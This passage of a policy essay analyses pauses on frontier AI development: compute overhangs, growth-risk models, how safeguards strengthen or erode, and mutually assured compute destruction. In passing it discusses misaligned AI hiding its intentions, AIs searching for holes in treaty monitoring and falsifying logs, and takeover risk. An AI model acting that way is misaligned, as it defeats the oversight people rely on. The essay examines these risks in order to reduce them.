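The sceptic is right about the first case, and the last case is worse than the sceptic suggests. But the delay needs only modest safety progress to be worthwhile. To offset the other risks, research has to cut the step hazard in ten years by 14% without an overhang, or by 43% with the overhang.

Longer delays reduce total risk only up to a point. If research keeps halving the step hazard every ten years and there is no overhang, total risk is lowest with a 23-year delay, at 17%. With an overhang that grows at the rate in the table, the best delay is 25 years, but total risk is then 26%.

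In the model, a counts against delay on the assumption that a successful superintelligence would end the other risks. If it wouldn't, people would face those risks with or without a delay, and a delay without safety progress would not change the total risk.

However, a could be much higher than 0.5% if the world waits with dangerous AI already running. At 3% a year, total risk would be 38% even if research halved the step hazard, so launching today would be safer. The break-even point is about 1.8% a year. This matters for Plan A, which would keep billions of AIs at the level of top human experts confined for several years.

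Gan applies the same test to pauses in the 18-month scenario described earlier. At the start, a month's pause with the usual amount of safety research removes about 0.119 of later hazard and adds only 0.002 while the lab waits. From month 15.9, a pause adds more hazard than it removes, because the model the lab would pause at is itself dangerous and little later hazard is left to reduce.

Gan also calculates the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. Cutting the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 7.7% raises the risk from 75% to about 80%, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model. Making the lab do its research with models that are 21 months old raises the risk to about 92%, because this slows progress most towards the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

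### Does an overhang make the step worse?

People have worried about overhangs since the first calls for a pause. Belrose pointed out in 2023 that most proposals covered software but not chips. If the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every 2.5 years, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Lifting the pause all at once would then cause a sudden jump in capability. Governments could lift it gradually instead, but Belrose doubted they would do so carefully once the pause had become a political fight.

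In July 2026, Tom Davidson made a stronger version of this criticism against Plan A for Forethought. He compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates, then filling the city with dry tinder. If the deal collapsed in 2033, with 100 times as much computing power in the world, AI-driven development would be about 25 times as fast as without the plan. If it collapsed in 2040, with 10,000 times as much, development would be roughly 600 times as fast, and a year of progress would take less than a day.

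Unused algorithms would add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, and the member countries decide which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who cheated could start using all the banned ones almost immediately. The number of companies and countries with enough computing power to try this would grow through the 2030s.

A commenter on Forethought's post objected that more chips can't speed up everything. Researchers who must wait a week to see the result of an attempt would still have to wait a week with 10,000 times the computing power. If a tenth of the work is like this, even unlimited computing power would make development only ten times as fast, so a year of progress would take about five weeks. That is still very little time to respond, but it is much better than a day.

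Davidson's numbers measure speed, not how much speed adds to risk. Following Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, suppose the hazard at any moment is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time it lasts, so it multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, as in Russian roulette, speed makes no difference to the total.

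| Value of ζ | Step hazard at 25 times the speed | Step hazard at 600 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 1.4 times higher | 1.9 times higher |
| 1.5 | 5 times higher | 24 times higher |

Nobody has measured ζ for AI. It is probably above 1 when a model's successor arrives within hours, because people can't test the model and correct its faults in that time. Belrose thinks almost all the risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden progress of this kind.

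Gan's model gives the opposite result for an early pause because it sets ζ at 1. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 70%, even if researchers learn nothing from it. Computing power keeps growing while the lab waits, so the lab then moves faster through the stages at which its models are dangerous to have around. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the danger of waiting outweighs this benefit. Gan says the result might not hold if the hazard rose more than proportionally with speed.

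How much the overhang matters also depends on how dangerous AI development would be without the deal. Davidson points out that if extinction is already 99% likely, faster progress can't make things much worse. But if the risk would otherwise have been 10%, because a shortage of chips would have kept AI from rapidly improving itself, the overhang could do a lot of harm. Multiplying the step hazard by five would raise a 10% risk to 41%, but could add at most one percentage point to a 99% risk. The overhang is therefore a stronger objection to Plan A's chips for people who think the risk is about 10% than for people who think catastrophe is almost certain.

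### More chips or better software?

Davidson's alternative is to hold computing power steady and let AI improve slowly through better software. This would leave much less room for a sudden jump in AI capabilities if the slowdown collapsed, so a collapse would be less dangerous.

The main argument for adding chips is that the resulting AIs are probably easier to control. With plenty of computing power, developers can get more capability from very large models that reason in readable words. To get the same capability from fewer chips, they might have to use "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read. Davidson accepts that this is an important advantage. But unless a ban on neuralese is permanent, someone will eventually have to learn to align models that use it, and readable AIs could help with that under either plan.

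Adding chips also lets the economy grow. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor. Under the software plan, Davidson would favour algorithms that work well only at large scale and design them to run badly on the chips secret projects would have, so that leaked algorithms would be less useful to those projects.

The choice depends on how likely the deal is to collapse and how much harm the overhang would then do. Suppose ten years of research with more chips would cut the step hazard by three-quarters, while the software plan would only halve it. Under the software plan, a collapse multiplies the remaining step hazard by 1.2. Other risks are again 0.5% a year. The deal has a 48% chance of collapsing, and any collapse comes in the tenth year.

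| Plan | Total risk if the deal holds | Total risk if it collapses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips, and a collapse triples the step hazard | 13% | 27% | 20% |
| More chips, and a collapse multiplies it by five | 13% | 39% | 26% |
| Better software | 20% | 23% | 22% |

With numbers this uncertain, it makes sense to choose the plan that is easier to change, so Davidson leans towards software. But Davidson is still unsure which plan is safer, and thinks the AI Futures Project is unsure too.

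Plan A would also give China a much better chance of winning a race than it has today if the deal collapsed, unless the two countries carried out their threat to destroy each other's data centres. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's AI computing power and China has 8%. By 2040 the shares are 35% and 20%, and China has access to the same published algorithms. Davidson thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator, but that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

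### Can slowing down be dangerous in itself?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology can raise the total risk even if it creates no overhang. They begin with state risk, and assume that the hazard at any time depends only on how advanced technology is. Total hazard can then be added up over levels of technology instead of years:

H = sum over all levels of (hazard at that level × time spent there)

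Moving faster reduces the time spent at each level of technology. If the sum of the hazard over all time is finite, a temporary acceleration makes it smaller, even if the next few levels are more dangerous than today's. If the sum is infinite, catastrophe is certain eventually, with or without a temporary acceleration. A permanent standstill is the worst choice, because the current hazard then continues for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might drop, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks happened often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

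A delay of ordinary length has a small effect on total risk. In the paper's main simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, standing still for ten years would lower it by a little over 0.6 points. The delay would still reduce total risk if it also cut the step hazard in the earlier example by more than 3%.

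A permanent slowdown is much worse. Technology grows exponentially in the simulation. If it grew only with the fourth power of time, which is still rapid at first, the formula implies that catastrophe would eventually be certain, because society would get richer too slowly for its safety spending to reduce the hazard fast enough.

The argument covers only an acceleration or slowdown that affects everything equally, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose safety improves with the calendar however fast A grows:

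hazard = A / (1 + t)²

If A grows with the square root of 1 + t, H is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If A stays at 1, H is 1 and the chance of survival rises to 37%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, H is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. An AI pause is meant to work like the second case, holding capability constant while safety research continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that encouraging vaccines and discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well do more good than changing the speed of all research.

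They also assume that governments respond sensibly to danger, spending more on safety as people get richer. An online commenter on a 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. The objection seems especially strong for AI, since the United States and China are already rich and are still racing to develop it.

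The case for speed is weaker when risk comes from taking steps. If ζ is 1 and policy doesn't change, the growth rate doesn't affect total risk. A sensible government might still be able to make faster progress safer, because some precautions protect against several dangers at once. For example, testing sewage for new pathogens costs the same whether one risky experiment is under way or two. But two experiments in separate laboratories need twice as much safety equipment.

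The abstract of the latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, from December 2025, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, takes this to mean that once danger exists, slowing technological progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. That doesn't follow, because the safest rate could be above zero and still well below the present one. According to a passage that 2PM quotes, faster growth increases the risk from transitions when hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. Pausing the most advanced AI would also let most other technology keep improving.

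### What people gain if security never comes

If no secure state is possible, every path ends in catastrophe, but some take much longer than others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that when society never becomes safe enough to survive for ever, faster growth can shorten its expected life. For example, a world that stopped developing at a hazard of 0.1% a year would last 1,000 years on average, while one that grew quickly into a permanent hazard of 1% a year would last about 100. They note in a set of slides that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down.

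If the step has a 30% chance of killing everyone, postponing it by ten years gives each person alive today up to three more years of life on average, minus any years lost to other risks in that decade. Children born in that decade get some life instead of none. But people who fall ill during the delay may miss a cure that superintelligence would have found, a loss that Bostrom's timing model includes.

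The world can also become better prepared over time in ways that have little to do with alignment research. Kokotajlo's examples include a public that understands AI better, a rule that developers must prove their systems safe, and widespread lie detectors or monitoring that protects privacy. But Kokotajlo also thinks the world could become worse prepared over a few decades.

Learning how dangerous the step is can reduce total risk even if nobody makes it safer. Suppose experts think the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 55%, ten years of research will show which, and other risks are 0.5% a year. If the step's risk is 5%, developers go ahead after the research, and the total risk including the wait is about 10%. If it is 55%, governments extend the halt by another century, during which the other risks bring the total to 42%. The average is 26%, compared with 30% for launching today. If the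 other risks were 0.1% a year, the average would be 8%.

After that century, the world would still have to decide whether to take the step. The halt would also have to last 110 years, about twice as long as the longest restraint in the historical table has lasted so far. Still, a government can change its mind while it waits, but probably not after it has launched a superintelligence.

The chance to choose later can also disappear. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defence of the plan, warns that a pause that doesn't reduce the risk of an AI takeover can leave the world worse off than before. By the end of the pause, governments may have used up the political support for it and their lead over other developers, and there may be more chips for the next race. The paper says that even a naive slowdown would probably be better than none, but that moving from a naive slowdown to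 a well-managed one would help more than moving from none to a naive one.

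## Which safeguards grow stronger with time, and which wear out?

A safeguard is self-reinforcing if its chance of failing in a given year falls as it ages, and self-eroding if that chance rises. A pause that uses up its own political support is self-eroding, because it is more likely to collapse in its tenth year than in its first. Some other restraints are self-reinforcing, because they get harder to overturn as they age.

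To see how much this matters, take three safeguards that each have a 50% chance of surviving ten years. The chance of surviving t years is

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 × (t / 10)^k)

The hazard falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1.

| Safeguard | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | Chance of ten more years after surviving ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing (k = 0.5) | 61% | 50% | 38% | 25% | 75% |
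| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 50% |
| Self-eroding (k = 2) | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.002% | 13% |

The self-eroding safeguard is the best of the three for a five-year job and hopeless for a forty-year one.

Average lifespan does not show this difference. If all three safeguards lasted 20 years on average, the self-reinforcing one would have only a 29% chance of surviving 15 years, compared with 64% for the self-eroding one. The self-reinforcing safeguard would usually fail earlier, but its average would be raised by the few cases in which it lasted a very long time. Anyone planning for a secure state in about 15 years would therefore want to know k as well as the average.

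The curve is a Weibull distribution, which engineers use to predict when machines will fail. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) applies it to how long an alien civilisation's technology might remain detectable. Even with k at 0.5, the total hazard grows without limit, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.1%. A self-reinforcing safeguard gives people much more time, but it doesn't by itself make the world secure.

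### Do real restraints get safer with age?

The estimates quoted earlier for a deal under Plan A were roughly a 37.5% chance of failure within five years and 48% within ten. Together they imply a k of about 0.48. If that pattern continued, the deal would have a 28% chance of lasting 40 years, compared with 7% under a constant hazard.

The five arms treaties between rival powers suggest the opposite. None ended in its first ten years, but all had ended within 32, and a rough fit gives a k of about 2.5. But there are only five of them, and two simply expired.

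An AI treaty could first grow stronger and then wear out. It might have a risky start, some steady years and then a rising danger of cheating, a pattern engineers call a bathtub curve.

Wars, for example, become less likely to end the longer they last. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) fits the same curve to their durations and finds a k of about 0.36. In a simpler version of its model, a war has a 57% chance of ending in each of its early years but only 9% in each later year.

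A hazard can fall without anything getting stronger, though. *General collections demography model with multiple risks* (2024) notes that weak components fail early and leave the robust ones behind. If half of all treaties had a constant hazard of 20% a year and the other half 1%, the average hazard among the survivors would fall from 10.5% at the start to 3.5% after ten years and 1.4% after twenty, although no treaty had changed. In that case, a government that had signed a fragile treaty would have to strengthen it, because the treaty wouldn't become safer with age.

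### What makes a restraint stronger?

A rule gains defenders when people build businesses and careers that depend on it. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that a country such as Mongolia might host foreign data centres in return for money, the ability to see what happens inside them and perhaps part ownership. The host country would then have good reason to keep the deal going. Companies would also watch one another, since each would gain by persuading regulators that a competitor's new method was dangerous.

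The cost of complying can also fall, as it did under the Montreal Protocol when substitutes improved. The equipment for verifying Plan A would cost a few billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre, so little that companies might stop noticing it.

Habits and taboos can outlast the people who started them. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and each year that passes makes another use harder to imagine. Taboos form most easily around acts that everyone can recognise. People could come to be horrified by giving an AI control of nuclear weapons, but probably not by a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A taboo's strength also depends on how much people would gain by breaking it.

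Safety knowledge also accumulates, and researchers keep it even if a treaty collapses. But it strengthens a safeguard only while it applies to the newest models.

### Could AI enforce an agreement for centuries?

Human institutions change partly because the people in them retire and their successors want different things. AI might remove that source of change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes "treaty bots", AI systems that both sides could check and then trust to enforce an agreement. Two countries could also verifiably build a treaty's terms into their automated armies. Such a commitment could last indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it. A government could go further by saving a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

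Copying makes this kind of institution unusually durable. If each of three copies had a 1% yearly chance of corruption, and engineers compared them every year and replaced any that differed, the chance of two being corrupted in the same year would be about 3 in 10,000. That assumes the copies fail independently. If the original had a hidden flaw, every copy would share it, and comparing them would not reveal it.

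How long this could last is uncertain. Holden Karnofsky lists very long-lasting societies as a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. *Weak point in “most important century”* calls his main discussion of them "pretty hand-wavy" and says it rests on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel rather than a detailed technical report. Riedel later co-wrote a much fuller study, *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, which argues that AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years or more. Physics may well permit that, but rival governments might never trust the same enforcer.

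An AI enforcer also needs to be aligned well enough for people to trust it with force, so it can't be the safeguard that gives researchers time to reach that level of alignment. It could be useful afterwards, for instance to enforce bans on methods that remained dangerous. Davidson worries about living for ever with banned algorithms that anyone could suddenly start using, but suggests that aligned AI might enforce the ban indefinitely.

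### What wears a restraint out?

Some safeguards weaken as technology advances. A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models every year as algorithms improve, and growing stocks of chips shorten the time a country would need to cheat. Countries also have more reason to cheat as the benefits they give up by complying grow.

Memory of the danger also fades, and new leaders may never have shared the original fear. An American president who signed a deal in 2029 would have to leave office by January 2037, so a deal meant to last until 2040 would need at least one successor's support. Kokotajlo imagines a strongly pro-AI successor taking office after some real progress on alignment. In his scenario, American companies say they now see a safe path to superintelligence, and other countries doubt it but aren't frightened enough to stop the companies.

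Expertise can disappear without anyone deciding to cut it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that specialists in long-term risks leave institutions where crises keep interrupting their work. Within decades, an institution may lose the ability to plan for the long term. Rebuilding it would compete for money with the latest emergency and with AI systems that already do much of the work, so the institution might rationally never do so.

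Even a well-funded programme can lose skills it stops using. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads, in 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, most of the people who knew the process had left and the records were incomplete, so engineers spent years working out how to make it again. Treaty inspectors who find nothing for ten years could also lose their skills, especially if the best of them can earn more at AI companies.

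### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's main protection against the deal breaking down is a good test of these ideas because it is meant to last a decade while the economy changes enormously. The AI Futures Project calls it mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapses, each side destroys the data centres the other has built since the deal began, so neither can use them to race.

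Kokotajlo recommends two ways of doing this. One is a kill switch that would disable new American chips unless they kept receiving coded messages from China, and new Chinese chips unless they kept receiving them from the United States. The other is the plan to put new American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, each country could seize the other's sites, though the operators would presumably wreck the chips first to keep them out of enemy hands. Kokotajlo hopes this would cause economic damage with little bloodshed, whereas a missile strike on data centres outside Washington could start a world war.

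Davidson sees three difficulties, which are detecting a violation in time, destroying the chips in time, and being willing to destroy them at all.

**Detecting a violation.** Davidson's figures imply that a secret intelligence explosion would last about two weeks in 2033 but could be over in about 15 hours in 2040. Inspectors who took three days to confirm that a country was cheating might therefore be in time in 2033 but could be too late in 2040. The country might also copy its models and methods to another site before losing its data centres. Millions of AIs at the level of top experts could search for holes in the monitoring, so Davidson proposes that AI developers everywhere train their models to refuse such work.

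Kokotajlo proposes publishing research logs as the work happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments can read them immediately. If an auditor visits monthly, a cheat can go unchecked for up to a month. Continuous logs are much better, but only if the cheat hasn't found a way to falsify them.

**Destroying the chips.** A country preparing to cheat could secretly disable the kill switches and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres. Preventing cheating gets harder as more countries catch up. If Europe's data centres were split between places the United States could reach and places China could reach, neither country could stop Europe without the other. The United States would have to trust China to do its share, and China might instead join Europe in breaking the deal.

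Davidson worries most that a country might not choose to carry out the threat, and this difficulty gets worse as the economy grows. A country that carried it out would lose its own data centres and, by the late 2030s, most of its physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. The pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

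A simple calculation shows how this weakens the threat. Let d be the share of what a country values that it would lose by carrying out the threat, and p the chance that it will lose everything if it does nothing. If destroying the chips would remove the danger, it is worthwhile only when p is greater than d. Early in the deal, when d might be 5%, a government should act if p is 10%. Later, if d had risen to 40%, it should hold back even if p were one in three. If destroying the chips only halved the chance of losing everything that was left, p would have to exceed about 57% to justify acting when d is 40%.

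Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be huge and thinks they should be, because otherwise countries would threaten each other's data centres over trade disputes. He says that a government that declines to act must have judged the risk to be fairly low, and that the world would still be better off than in today's race. But the calculation shows that what a government treats as low enough depends on what it would lose, so by 2040 it might accept a risk that it would have done a great deal to prevent in 2030.

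The two countries would also lose unequal amounts. Under the plan, each keeps some chips in storage, safe from the other, in proportion to what it had before the deal. Destroying the rest would leave China with a tenth as much computing power as the United States, down from more than half as much. China would therefore have a special reason not to carry out the threat, and might suspect the United States of looking for an excuse to carry it out.

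*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a related form of deterrence, in which states sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate with AI. A state that did this wouldn't automatically lose its own data centres, so acting would be easier, but it would risk retaliation and war. The threat of sabotage could also weaken over time, as states learned to protect their projects and spread them across more sites.

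Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AIs that would bomb the data centres without asking anyone if they detected a violation. Economic growth would then no longer make the threat less believable, but it would make a mistaken strike more damaging, and a 0.5% yearly chance of a false alarm would add up to about 5% over eleven years. Governments would therefore have a growing reason to switch the system off. Holding computing power steady seems a better remedy, because the damage from a strike would then grow more slowly.

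### Sorting the safeguards

| Safeguard | Type | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of power, chips or money | Self-eroding | Somebody eventually pays for more, or chips get cheaper |
| Missing idea | Uncertain | Long failure suggests the idea is hard to find, but better hardware may make an old one work |
| Fixed limit on training compute | Self-eroding | Better algorithms make a legal model more capable |
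| Control of chipmaking equipment | Self-eroding | Excluded countries build their own |
| Treaty between rival powers | Self-reinforcing, then self-eroding | Inspectors gain trust at first, but cheating later takes less time |
| Threat to destroy data centres | Self-eroding | It costs more to carry out and leaves less time to act |
| Misuse filters and threat detection | Self-eroding unless renewed | Attackers and models keep changing |
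| Clean-air systems and proven software | Self-reinforcing if maintained | Each addition protects against threats that don't exist yet |
| Taboo on a clearly recognisable act | Self-reinforcing | Each year without a breach makes one more shocking |
| Safety knowledge | Mostly self-reinforcing | Researchers keep what they learn, though some of it becomes outdated |
| Enforcement by trusted AI | Strongly self-reinforcing | Copies don't age or change their minds |

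Most safeguards that governments could put in place within a few years are self-eroding. The self-reinforcing ones generally take longer to build or depend on unfinished research. But a self-eroding safeguard is most reliable when it is new, so a compute limit could be very useful for five or ten years if people spent that time equipping buildings with clean-air systems and learning how to align AI.

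### Repairing a safeguard, or replacing it

Maintenance can make a self-eroding safeguard last much longer. If governments restored the safeguard in the opening example to its original condition every five years, its chance of lasting 40 years would rise from 0.002% to 25%. Restoring a treaty might mean lowering the compute threshold, training new inspectors, removing surplus chips and showing new leaders what existing models can do without their safeguards.

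The same treatment would harm a self-reinforcing safeguard. If governments scrapped it every five years and started again, its chance of lasting 40 years would fall from 25% to 2%, because it would never get past its fragile early years. So a treaty's technical limits should probably be easy to revise and its basic promise hard to reopen.

A sunset clause reopens a whole rule to negotiation by ending it on a set date unless the parties renew it. New START reached such a date in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up were key obstacles to extending it. The treaty therefore ended when relations were too poor to replace it, which is also when a limit is most useful.

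How long a rule lasts depends heavily on what happens when the parties fail to agree. Suppose they review it every five years, with a 70% chance of agreeing on anything at each review. If the rule ends unless they renew it, it has a 24% chance of surviving four reviews. If it continues unless they agree to lift it, it survives all four, and once lifting becomes sensible, they take about two extra years on average to do so. For a dangerous technology, that delay seems worth accepting. But if the chance of agreement is only 10%, the extra wait averages 45 years.

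### When a ban outlasts its purpose

Restraints meant to be temporary sometimes stay in place. In March 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Germany shut its oldest reactors and imposed a three-month suspension on a plan to extend the lives of its reactors. That summer, its parliament voted to phase out nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023. By contrast, an American pause on funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous began in 2014 and ended in 2017, when the government had a new system for reviewing them. That pause, like the recombinant DNA moratorium, was tied to a specific task that people could finish.

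An AI pause might be more like the German case. If a misaligned AI could hide its intentions, developers might never be able to prove that a system was safe, and a rule requiring such proof would keep the pause going by default. People who wanted to protect their jobs or disliked change could also support the pause. A longer pause also builds up a larger overhang, which could help keep the pause in place by making it look more dangerous to lift every year.

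That last effect makes the ban harder to lift but no harder to break. A law-abiding country might feel unable to end the ban while a secret project had more and more to gain from cheating.

Keeping the ban effective for many decades could also require more and more surveillance. The human brain runs on less power than most light bulbs, so dangerous AI might eventually run on equipment small enough to hide in a house. Enforcing the ban then might mean watching nearly everybody. An institution with that power could become a permanent tyranny.

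The record of arms control suggests that early collapse is the greater danger for a moratorium between rival powers. A national moratorium is more likely to last too long, since it doesn't need other countries' agreement and its supporters can defend it at every election. But it does little to stop developers elsewhere. The worst combination would be a reckless country continuing development while a few careful ones were unable to resume it.

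Clear exit conditions reduce the risk of keeping a restraint too long, and they can also help it last as long as it is needed. A country may find it easier to keep complying with a ban if it knows what would end the ban and can see progress towards that. Lifting the ban in stages would help further. For instance, a treaty could permit narrow medical models after one set of tests while keeping the limit on general systems. Each relaxation would make the remaining limits easier to comply with, but it would also give companies an exemption they could lobby to expand.

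An AI enforcer would need a way to lift the ban built in from the start, since people might be unable to add one later. The simplest would be a switch that works only if several parties agree. Suppose that in a given decade each party has a 20% chance of wanting to lift the ban too early, and an 80% chance of agreeing to lift it when that is safe. With two independent parties, the chance of lifting the ban too early is 4%, and the chance of lifting it when that is safe is 64%. With five, the chances fall to 0.03% and 33%. Real governments are swayed by the same moods and make the same mistakes, so the protection against lifting the ban too early would be weaker than these numbers suggest.
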